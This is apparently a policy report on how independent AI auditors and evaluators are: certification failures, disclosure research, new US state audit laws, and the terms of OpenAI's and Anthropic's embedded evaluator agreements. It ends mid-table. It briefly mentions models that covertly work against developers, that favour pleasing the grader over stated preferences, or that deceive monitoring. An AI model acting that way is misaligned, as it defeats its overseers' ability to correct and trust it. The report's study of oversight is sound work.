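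TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with his figures, because a certifier can improve every site it admits and still have members that are worse than average. TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy and set no limit on how many emails a site could send. The seal might therefore have been accurate about what it certified and still have misled visitors who took it as a general sign of honesty.

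Edelman also found that TRUSTe's members became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 members in January 2006. The trend is approximate because he judged past members by their later behaviour. But it fits his suggestion that respectable early members gave the seal a reputation that worse sites then exploited. The same could happen to a new credential for AI auditors if evaluators that readers already trust are the first to get it.

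A certifier can also fail to apply its own rules. The US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC (2015), settled a complaint that the certifier TRUSTe had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

### What an accredited certifier checked at a breast-implant factory

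The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone, a fraud that French inspectors exposed in 2010. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had been assessing PIP under European medical device rules, with official authority to do so.

TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had implants tested. A German patient argued in court that PIP's invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that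 a device might not meet the requirements. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

Patients and surgeons cared about what was in the implants. The certifier's official status was genuine, but they couldn't learn from it that the certifier had never tested an implant.

AI certification has a similar gap. A developer can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including what their staff must know about AI. It builds on a general standard that already requires certifiers to manage threats to their impartiality. An accreditation body can check a certifier against these requirements, and the certifier checks the developer's management system, which is supposed to produce safe models.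 But nobody in this chain has to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets a minimum standard for certifiers. It should keep out those whose staff know nothing about AI, which is useful, but it doesn't show how thoroughly an accredited certifier examined a particular developer.

### Non-profit status and statements of independence

Some evaluators are non-profits, which readers may take as a sign of good faith. The usual economic argument for this comes from *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hansmann, 1980). When customers can't judge quality, a company can cut corners and pay the savings to its owners. A non-profit isn't allowed to distribute profits, so its managers have less reason to cut corners.

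Non-profit status meets Spence's condition for one bad motive, since a founder who wants to get rich by cheating gives up more by choosing it than one who doesn't. If skipping half the tests saved $200,000, a company's owner could keep the money, but a non-profit's director could not legally pay it out as a dividend. But she could still use it to raise her salary or hire more staff, and she may care a great deal about the organisation's survival. Non-profit status also doesn't protect an evaluator's access to models, and it isn't evidence of skill.

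TRUSTe shows that non-profit status can mean little. It was a non-profit until July 2008, including when Edelman found its members less trustworthy than other sites. It had no shareholders to profit from its fees, but it still relied on fees from the sites it certified. Esther Dyson, one of its founders, called it "a little too corporate".

A label such as "non-profit" can also stay in use after it stops being true. Inside Privacy reports that before 2008, TRUSTe required its clients to state in their privacy policies that it was an "independent, non-profit organization". The FTC alleged that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company, it kept recertifying clients that had not updated the statement. A reader can at least check an evaluator's legal form in official records.

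"We are independent" is much harder to check and does not meet Spence's condition. A more specific statement is better. An evaluator might write that the developer supplied 12 per cent of the evaluator's income last year and that nobody on the audit team had worked for the developer in the past three years. An honest evaluator gives up almost nothing by writing this. A dishonest one risks exposure by a former employee or an accountant, and perhaps a penalty. The statement can therefore help readers tell honest evaluators from dishonest ones, provided that somebody is likely to check it.

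### When an auditor discloses a conflict

A specific statement may reveal that the auditor has a conflict of interest, in which case readers should trust its report less. Even so, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can leave them worse off.

In one set of experiments on disclosure, people estimated quantities such as the value of the coins in a jar, with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more when their clients guessed too high. Clients generally did not discount these advisers' advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict, and disclosure could make the advice itself more biased.

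The researchers give two reasons for the extra bias, and *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines them further. An adviser may exaggerate more because she expects the client to discount what she says. She may also feel less obliged to hold back once she has warned the client. Suppose a jar contains $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the client guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $30 and the client guesses $26. The client discounts the advice by more than before, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so the error doubles from $3 to $6.

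In a dissertation of the same title, Cain explains why people discount conflicted advice too little. To discount it correctly, they would have to know how strongly the conflict affected this particular adviser, which is very hard to work out. They also find it difficult to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one experiment by other researchers, people's guesses about when Attila the Hun was defeated shifted towards a date made from the last digits of their telephone numbers. A reader who learns that a conflicted evaluator put a risk at 2 per cent may settle on an estimate too close to 2 per cent.

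Later experiments produced better results for disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. In these experiments, disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation (Koch and Schmidt), when clients could punish bad advice (Church and Kuang), and when professional norms required advisers to put clients first (Sah).

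Cain was defending his own earlier work in this review, but he and Banker raise a good objection. In the first two experiments, advisers knew a range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it, so clients or the system could establish that they had lied. The advisers in the 2005 study had less precise information, so a high figure might have been an honest mistake. Cain and Banker argue that real conflicts are more like this, because most biased professionals believe what they say. They also point out that some of Sah's experiments changed both the professional setting and the advisers' ability to deny lying, so it is hard to tell which change reduced the bias.

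If they are right, the value of disclosure depends on how easily someone can show the auditor was wrong. AI evaluators often have a lot of room for judgement. If competent evaluators could put a model's chance of completing a cyberattack anywhere between 5 and 40 per cent, an evaluator that favours the developer can report 10 per cent and nobody can prove it was biased. If a back-check put the figure between 30 and 35 per cent, the same report would be embarrassing, especially for an evaluator that had disclosed a conflict. So disclosure probably works better where someone also checks the results.

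Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They argue that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to help with AI audits, because evaluators compete for business from the developers they examine, whereas the advisers in the experiment competed for the people who needed accurate information.

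The experiments have other limits as evidence about audits. They involved individuals giving advice for small sums, while an insurer that reads an audit may have specialists who know how to discount it. They also can't show whether a disclosure rule would lead evaluators to avoid conflicts. Cain warns that people may instead try to avoid the conditions that trigger disclosure. For example, an evaluator that has to report cash from a developer might ask for computing credits instead.

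### California's registry and its voluntary designation

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a compulsory registry, and *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets auditors apply for a higher status as an "independent verification organization". *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California) then brought some of the deadlines forward, so the state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for the higher status by 1 May 2027 and open the registry by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors doing covered audits still starts on 1 January 2029.

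Both laws cover audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. They might not cover a voluntary test of what a model can do, so the evaluator might not have to register.

| Rule | What outsiders learn about a particular auditor |
|---|---|
| Register and pay a yearly fee | Almost nothing, as this is a minimum for entry |
| Describe its procedures and the basis for any claim that they are accurate | Something about diligence, unless it redacts the important parts as trade secrets |
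| Follow rules on conflicts of interest and recent employment | Little, as these are minimum standards of independence |
| State what it did not assess and what access it lacked | A lot about diligence, if the developer shares the report |
| Keep reports and evidence for at least ten years | Nothing directly, but an investigator could later check its diligence |
| Qualify for the voluntary designation | Possibly something about competence, depending on the criteria |
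| Report changes in its funding every year, if designated | Something about independence, if the report becomes public |

The registration fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so it is unlikely to keep bad auditors out. The agency must also state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. That is sensible, but auditors will have to display their registration numbers in their advertising, and people may still read the number as an endorsement, as visitors to websites read more into TRUSTe's seal than it certified.

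AB 1405's conflict rules are broad. An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count. The auditor also may not evaluate a system that it materially designed or operated for the auditee. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their profession's standards.

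The 12-month rule covers people who move from a developer to an auditor. For a year, the auditor may not assign them to audit anything for which they had material responsibility at the developer. Earlier versions of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with an auditee within a year of the audit. That would have been weak protection, and the final law provides even less. It bans auditors only from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so a lead tester could apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends.

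The report must describe any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. These are among the most useful facts a reader could have. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited developer, so a hospital or an insurer will see it only if the developer agrees or another rule requires it.

The ten-year rule makes it possible to check old work, but the law does not set up routine inspections. The agency may investigate when somebody reports a violation. The law also forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report them, which helps because staff are the most likely to know that their employer skipped tests. The agency must keep these reports but does not have to publish them. Publishing every accusation would be unfair, but the agency could publish those it had confirmed.

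### What the voluntary designation could certify

The designation under SB 813 could be more informative than registration because not every auditor will get it. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk, and its independence from the companies it assesses. A designated auditor may charge market rates, but its pay must not depend on the results. The agency must also develop procedures to suspend or remove auditors for reasons such as false statements or conflicts of interest.

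The designation's value will depend largely on criteria that the agency has yet to write. Nothing in the law prevents the agency from making applicants find hidden faults in test models and publishing how many each one found, which would give readers a direct measure of each applicant's accuracy. If the agency asks only for CVs and a description of methods, the designation will mostly show that an applicant submitted the required documents.

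According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Two levels would have given readers more information than a single pass mark. Edelman cites a theoretical result that, under general conditions, a certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum, which helps explain why single pass marks are common.

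Designated auditors must report each year on changes to their funding and governance that bear on their independence. If a developer supplied 40 per cent of an auditor's income when it applied and still does, there may be no change to report. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The law requires auditors only to submit their applications and reports to the state. Both would be more useful if the agency published them with the actual share of income each developer supplies.

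Adverse selection could also affect which developers choose to have audits. California does not require audits, but in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would reduce any damages by a tenth. A developer with a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 million in court would save $500,000 on average, which is less than the audit costs. A developer with a 30 per cent chance would save $3 million. If both could get a clean report, only the riskier one would have a financial reason to buy an audit. A strict audit could reverse this, because the riskier developer would risk getting a report that helped the plaintiff.

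### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois avoids this problem by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed the law in July 2026, making it the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must have an audit every year from 2028. Careful and careless developers will both be audited, so having an audit will not in itself show anything about the developer. But each developer will still choose its own auditor and could look for a lenient one.

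The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Both are minimum requirements for entry. The ban on financial interests clearly covers shares, but the Act does not define the term, and it is unclear whether a research grant or free computing credits would count. The hope of being hired again presumably does not count, since that would disqualify nearly every paid auditor. As in California, the fee may not depend on the findings.

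Outsiders will learn more from the Act's reporting rules. The auditor's report must name the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest and explain the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. It must also describe the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A reader could use the names to find out whether the lead auditor used to work for the developer, or whether the same people have returned every year. The report does not have to include the auditor's hours or fees.

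The developer makes the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Even the state receives the redacted version. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. These precautions may be justified, but they would make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

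These are also compliance audits, in which the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the Act's requirements. One requirement is that the developer follow its own published safety framework, so a pass will mean little if that framework is vague.

### The European criteria for external evaluators

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks them to have qualified independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect the developer's confidential information.

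These criteria set a minimum for competence and make it safer for developers to give evaluators access. They are much weaker evidence of whether an evaluator would publish an unwelcome result, and a strict confidentiality agreement could make publishing one harder. Readers also can't use them to tell which of two qualified evaluators is better.

A developer that follows the code can skip external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators exist. But a developer could also fail to find one because it offered too little time for the testing or insisted on approving the report. When a developer uses this exception, readers should ask which evaluators it approached and what terms it offered.

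## How independent are today's frontier AI evaluators, on the public record?

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would send staff to work inside the company and examine its models. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published the main terms of their agreements, which would normally be confidential. The terms give the two evaluators considerable freedom over their conclusions, but much less over what they can examine and what evidence they can publish.

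### Who the evaluators are

METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Transluce studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Irregular is a security-testing firm. The table also covers two public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Where an entry reads "not checked", the organisation may well publish the information, so the entry is not a sign of secrecy.

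| Evaluator | Legal form | Funders | Payment from developers | Other products | Known developers | Staff or ownership ties | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Not checked | About $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI for one investigation | Not checked | OpenAI | Not checked | Differs between projects |
| Apollo Research | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Watcher, a software product | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Not checked | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
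| Transluce | Non-profit | Not checked | No fee for the OpenAI pilot, but free computing | Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents | OpenAI | Not checked | Transluce, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and some results must stay private |
| Goodfire | Company | Not checked | Not checked | An interpretability platform | OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Not checked |
| Irregular | Company | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Not checked | Not checked |
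| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | UK government, about $80 million a year | Not checked | Not checked | OpenAI | Not checked | Not checked |
| CAISSI | Division of the US Commerce Department | US government, $10 million a year | Not checked | Not checked | OpenAI | Reports informally to a White House office | US government; it has stopped publishing its research |

All seven evaluators have worked with OpenAI or agreed to. OpenAI named five of them as outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which lists Irregular under its former name, Pattern Labs. The November agreements cover the other two. Anyone who has tested an unreleased model has some history with its developer, so that history is a weak reason to suspect any one evaluator. But a reader who wants a second opinion on OpenAI from someone without such a history must look outside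 this group.

Selling a product can make an evaluator more or less independent, depending on who buys it. Sales of Apollo's Watcher to ordinary businesses would make Apollo less dependent on AI developers' money, while sales to developers would give them another contract they could cancel.

Goodfire may have a larger conflict of interest than an audit fee would create. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even a 1 per cent chance of another such offer would be worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners. Turning down the first offer is some evidence that they value their independence, though they may just expect the company to be worth more later.

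Irregular illustrates a different conflict of interest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at Irregular. An evaluator whose mistake contributed to an incident has a reason to play it down, whatever it thinks of its client, so someone else should investigate the incident.

### How access creates dependence without payment

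An evaluator can depend on a developer that has never paid it. Suppose foundations give an evaluator $6 million a year because it can test unreleased models from three developers, and would cut this by a third if one developer shut it out. That developer could then cost the evaluator $2 million a year by refusing its next request for access, even though the evaluator's accounts show no income from the developer.

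A developer can also grant access a little at a time. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more access as its work proceeds and that OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. If Transluce sees something alarming, it may therefore need OpenAI's cooperation to confirm it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so an unreasonable refusal will at least have some consequences for OpenAI.

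Transluce and METR also have further work with OpenAI at stake. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. The six-week pilot starts in early December, so Transluce may well be writing its first report while it negotiates the second assessment. METR is in a similar position because it has only a preliminary agreement with OpenAI on the second of its two assessments.

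Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate in October 2026 that evaluators, including his own organisation, face this kind of "soft pressure", CalMatters reports. METR gains nothing obvious from this admission, which makes it more credible. But Saurous did not say that METR had ever given in to the pressure.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's account of evaluators who watch what they say is more worrying but less direct. In speaking to Jefferson Public Radio, she did not name the evaluators or give an example of a finding they had left out. So there is good reason to think evaluators feel the pressure, but little public evidence of how often it changes a report.

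### What OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower than he promised.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough | What happens inside models during training |
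| Access | Some code, training data, training records, saved versions of models and approved staff | Saved versions from that run, records of what the model did, and monitoring records | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Length | Six people for four months | Not checked | Six weeks | Not checked |
| Payment | Not checked | Not checked | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Not checked |
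| Publication | Two reports, with possible redactions | Not checked | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. Goodfire will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, which may make the models safer, but this does not count as a fourth independent check on OpenAI's claims.

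METR can decide what to look for within OpenAI's largest training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in its post that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. An evaluator that can investigate freely within a set scope can still miss a problem if the developer chooses a scope that excludes it. OpenAI's choice doesn't look like an attempt to hide something, because its largest run is an obvious place to look for trouble. But under the agreement, METR can't choose a different run if it has reason to suspect one.

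thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second assessment may come closer, because OpenAI has said it will share information on how test results affect its decisions about releasing models.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but needing OpenAI's approval may make an evaluator hesitate to nominate someone who has publicly criticised the company. If evaluators published how many of their nominees a developer had rejected, readers could judge whether this was a problem.

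Apollo is allowed to talk only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else there contacts Apollo, it must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a hidden problem probably won't if management has to hear about it first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages.

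Recent dismissals may discourage employees further. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face. All three say that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. They may hold a grudge, but they also saw some of these negotiations from the inside. Transluce confirms their main point, saying that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

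Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes many of the same criticisms, and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In a statement quoted by WXPR, OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

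### What the evaluators can publish

Apollo and Transluce control the conclusions of their reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, which in Apollo's case can include the evidence behind a conclusion. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. An outsider can't easily check that OpenAI keeps this promise, because a document can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive.

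Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. This protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and office gossip. It also means that if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and Apollo can't see the only records of it, OpenAI can keep the fact out of the report by declining to confirm it.

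However, OpenAI can't keep its refusal secret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. A reader can learn a lot from a refusal. Suppose a quarter of what employees tell Apollo would embarrass OpenAI, and OpenAI declines to confirm 80 per cent of the embarrassing statements and 20 per cent of the others. A refusal then raises the chance that the statement was embarrassing from 25 to 57 per cent, even though the reader never learns what the employee said.

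METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had weaker rights when they tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact it. They also could not disclose the redactions independently, so readers of the summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a few technical details or an important finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. Apollo's and Transluce's terms are better in this respect.

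The main restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Outsiders would find these results the hardest to replace, because they can test released models but not internal ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly with complaints. The committee may be able to make OpenAI fix a problem, but it will not necessarily tell outsiders, such as insurers or hospitals, about it.

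### What Anthropic and other developers have promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. One of them said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

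Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they establish a working relationship. This gives the least freedom to the evaluators that probably need it most, since a new evaluator has few other clients and no reputation. Evaluators also have an incentive to be agreeable at first, because they must earn editorial freedom from the company they are assessing. Anthropic could reduce the problem by setting a fixed date for its approval right to end.

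OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This account is consistent with the November agreements, but not with the terms METR and Redwood accepted in the summer. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so how much the evaluator can publish depends heavily on what the developer can call confidential.

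The developers worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A large evaluator could comply by assigning different staff to each developer if the rule applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for all its embedded access.

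Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When it announced this in September, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report its findings. A reader would also need to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic, because a consultancy's interests can extend well beyond the audit.

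Other developers have made less specific promises. OpenAI has cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, as a commitment to independent assessment of its safety controls. Google, Meta and xAI signed it too. Meta has also let Apollo Research test its Muse Spark model, and Apollo lists its findings in *Scheming research*.

### What researchers and evaluators have asked for

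More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the September 2026 letter, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Besides editorial control, they asked developers to use evaluators that disclose and address their conflicts of interest. They also wanted several groups of evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own safety employees.

OpenAI's agreements satisfy part of this, since they involve several groups, and Apollo and Transluce control their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. But the access falls well short of what the letter asks for, and it differs between the groups. Each group is investigating a different question with different evidence, so if Apollo overlooks something in the training data, neither METR nor Transluce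 is likely to catch it. Equal access would let evaluators check each other's work as well as OpenAI's.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare their terms without piecing them together from blog posts and news reports.

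A standard could also strengthen evaluators in negotiations. An evaluator that rejects a developer's terms on its own may lose the work to one that accepts them. The developer couldn't get weaker terms by switching evaluators if every qualified one insisted on the same minimum, but holding to that minimum is hard for an evaluator that is short of money or access.

### Are government evaluators any freer?

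A public body doesn't need a developer's fees, but somebody still controls its budget, staff and publications. In the US, that has recently looked like a serious weakness. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, the White House had asked officials at CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former officials who would not give their names.

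CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a report in The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to two White House officials whom the Commerce Secretary had already invited to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official said the move would solve coordination problems.

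Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. AP gave no example of this happening, and others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. The White House wants the US to lead the world in AI, so it would not welcome a damaging report on an American model. CAISSI's staff now answer to the White House and have little protection if they publish such a report. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISSI has had only an acting director since.

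CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely some systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. This is more informative than the reporting line because it doesn't depend on anonymous sources and it directly affects readers, who can't use CAISSI's unpublished findings.

OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a stronger evaluator, and CAISI needs the help because it has only $10 million a year. But an agency that relies on the companies it tests to defend its budget has a reason not to annoy them.

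The UK institute has about eight times as much money as its American counterpart, according to AP. It also has fewer domestic developers to protect, which may make it easier for it to criticise OpenAI or Anthropic. However, the British government may want those companies to invest in the country. OpenAI voluntarily gave the institute early versions of its o3 model, and an institute that relies on voluntary access faces the same problem as METR, however much money it has.

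### The case for the present arrangements

Despite these pressures, evaluators still publish criticism of developers that cooperate with them. Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes how Apollo released its own paper on its tests of OpenAI's o1, with additional results, alongside OpenAI's account. Apollo and OpenAI have also jointly published evidence that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favour pleasing the grader over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. METR and Redwood publicly reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, even though they worked under restrictive terms.

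These examples are good evidence that evaluators don't simply say what developers want, but weak evidence that they are completely independent, because outsiders see only the criticisms that are published. An evaluator that found four serious faults and had only a 50 per cent chance of reporting each one would still have a 94 per cent chance of publishing at least one.

Reputation may also restrain a non-profit evaluator more than it does an accounting firm. If its donors and staff are there because they want honest testing, they have good reason to leave once they learn that it hid a result. This could make up for its small number of clients, provided that the concealment is discovered. Transluce has said that its access is not employee-like, which undercuts a promise by OpenAI's chief executive. An evaluator anxious to please would likely have left that out.

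Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some control, including security and, as the Frontier Model Forum argues, the need to fit an assessment to the model and the assessor's qualifications. They have also given access voluntarily for years. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. thezvi writes that no one forced OpenAI to sign the November agreements and that the evaluators it chose are credible.

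If Apollo, METR and Transluce had refused to work without employee-like access, OpenAI might have improved its offer, or it might have gone ahead with no embedded evaluators. Good evaluators have some bargaining power because their expertise is scarce, but not much while a developer can do without them. In 2028, Illinois's compulsory audits will remove that option for the largest developers.

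## How could the signals be combined to assess a frontier AI audit?

An outsider assessing an evaluator will usually find some reassuring features, some worrying ones and a lot of missing information. Adding up points for the good features would be a mistake, because expert staff can't make up for a contract that forbids the evaluator to publish. Two schemes from 2026 are better options, one describing how deeply an auditor examined a developer and the other grading how independent the auditor and its evidence were.

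### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor would state the level in its report so that readers know how much it checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor should catch | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Capabilities that need skilled testing to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
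| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test records, staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; test results the developer picked because they looked good | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
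| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently chosen teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The higher levels are meant to rule out what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company. For example, a developer's public chatbot may have good safeguards while its own staff use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot would reveal little about the internal version.

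A level mainly describes the auditor's opportunity to find faults, and a careless team can waste months of access. The levels also require more independence as they rise, and at AAL-3 the auditee can no longer pay for the audit. Real audits may not fit this pattern. Apollo's work inside OpenAI lasts four months and includes some training data, as an AAL-2 audit might, but Apollo can talk only to approved staff. A reader would learn more from those details than from either label.

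Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and give no figures for how often an audit at each level would miss a fault. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and were unsure whether heavy investment could make the top two levels feasible in 2027.

### Grading the auditor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol for audits of AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision. The protocol also covers AI agents that work as auditors. It grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three questions and takes the lowest grade as the overall grade.

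| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
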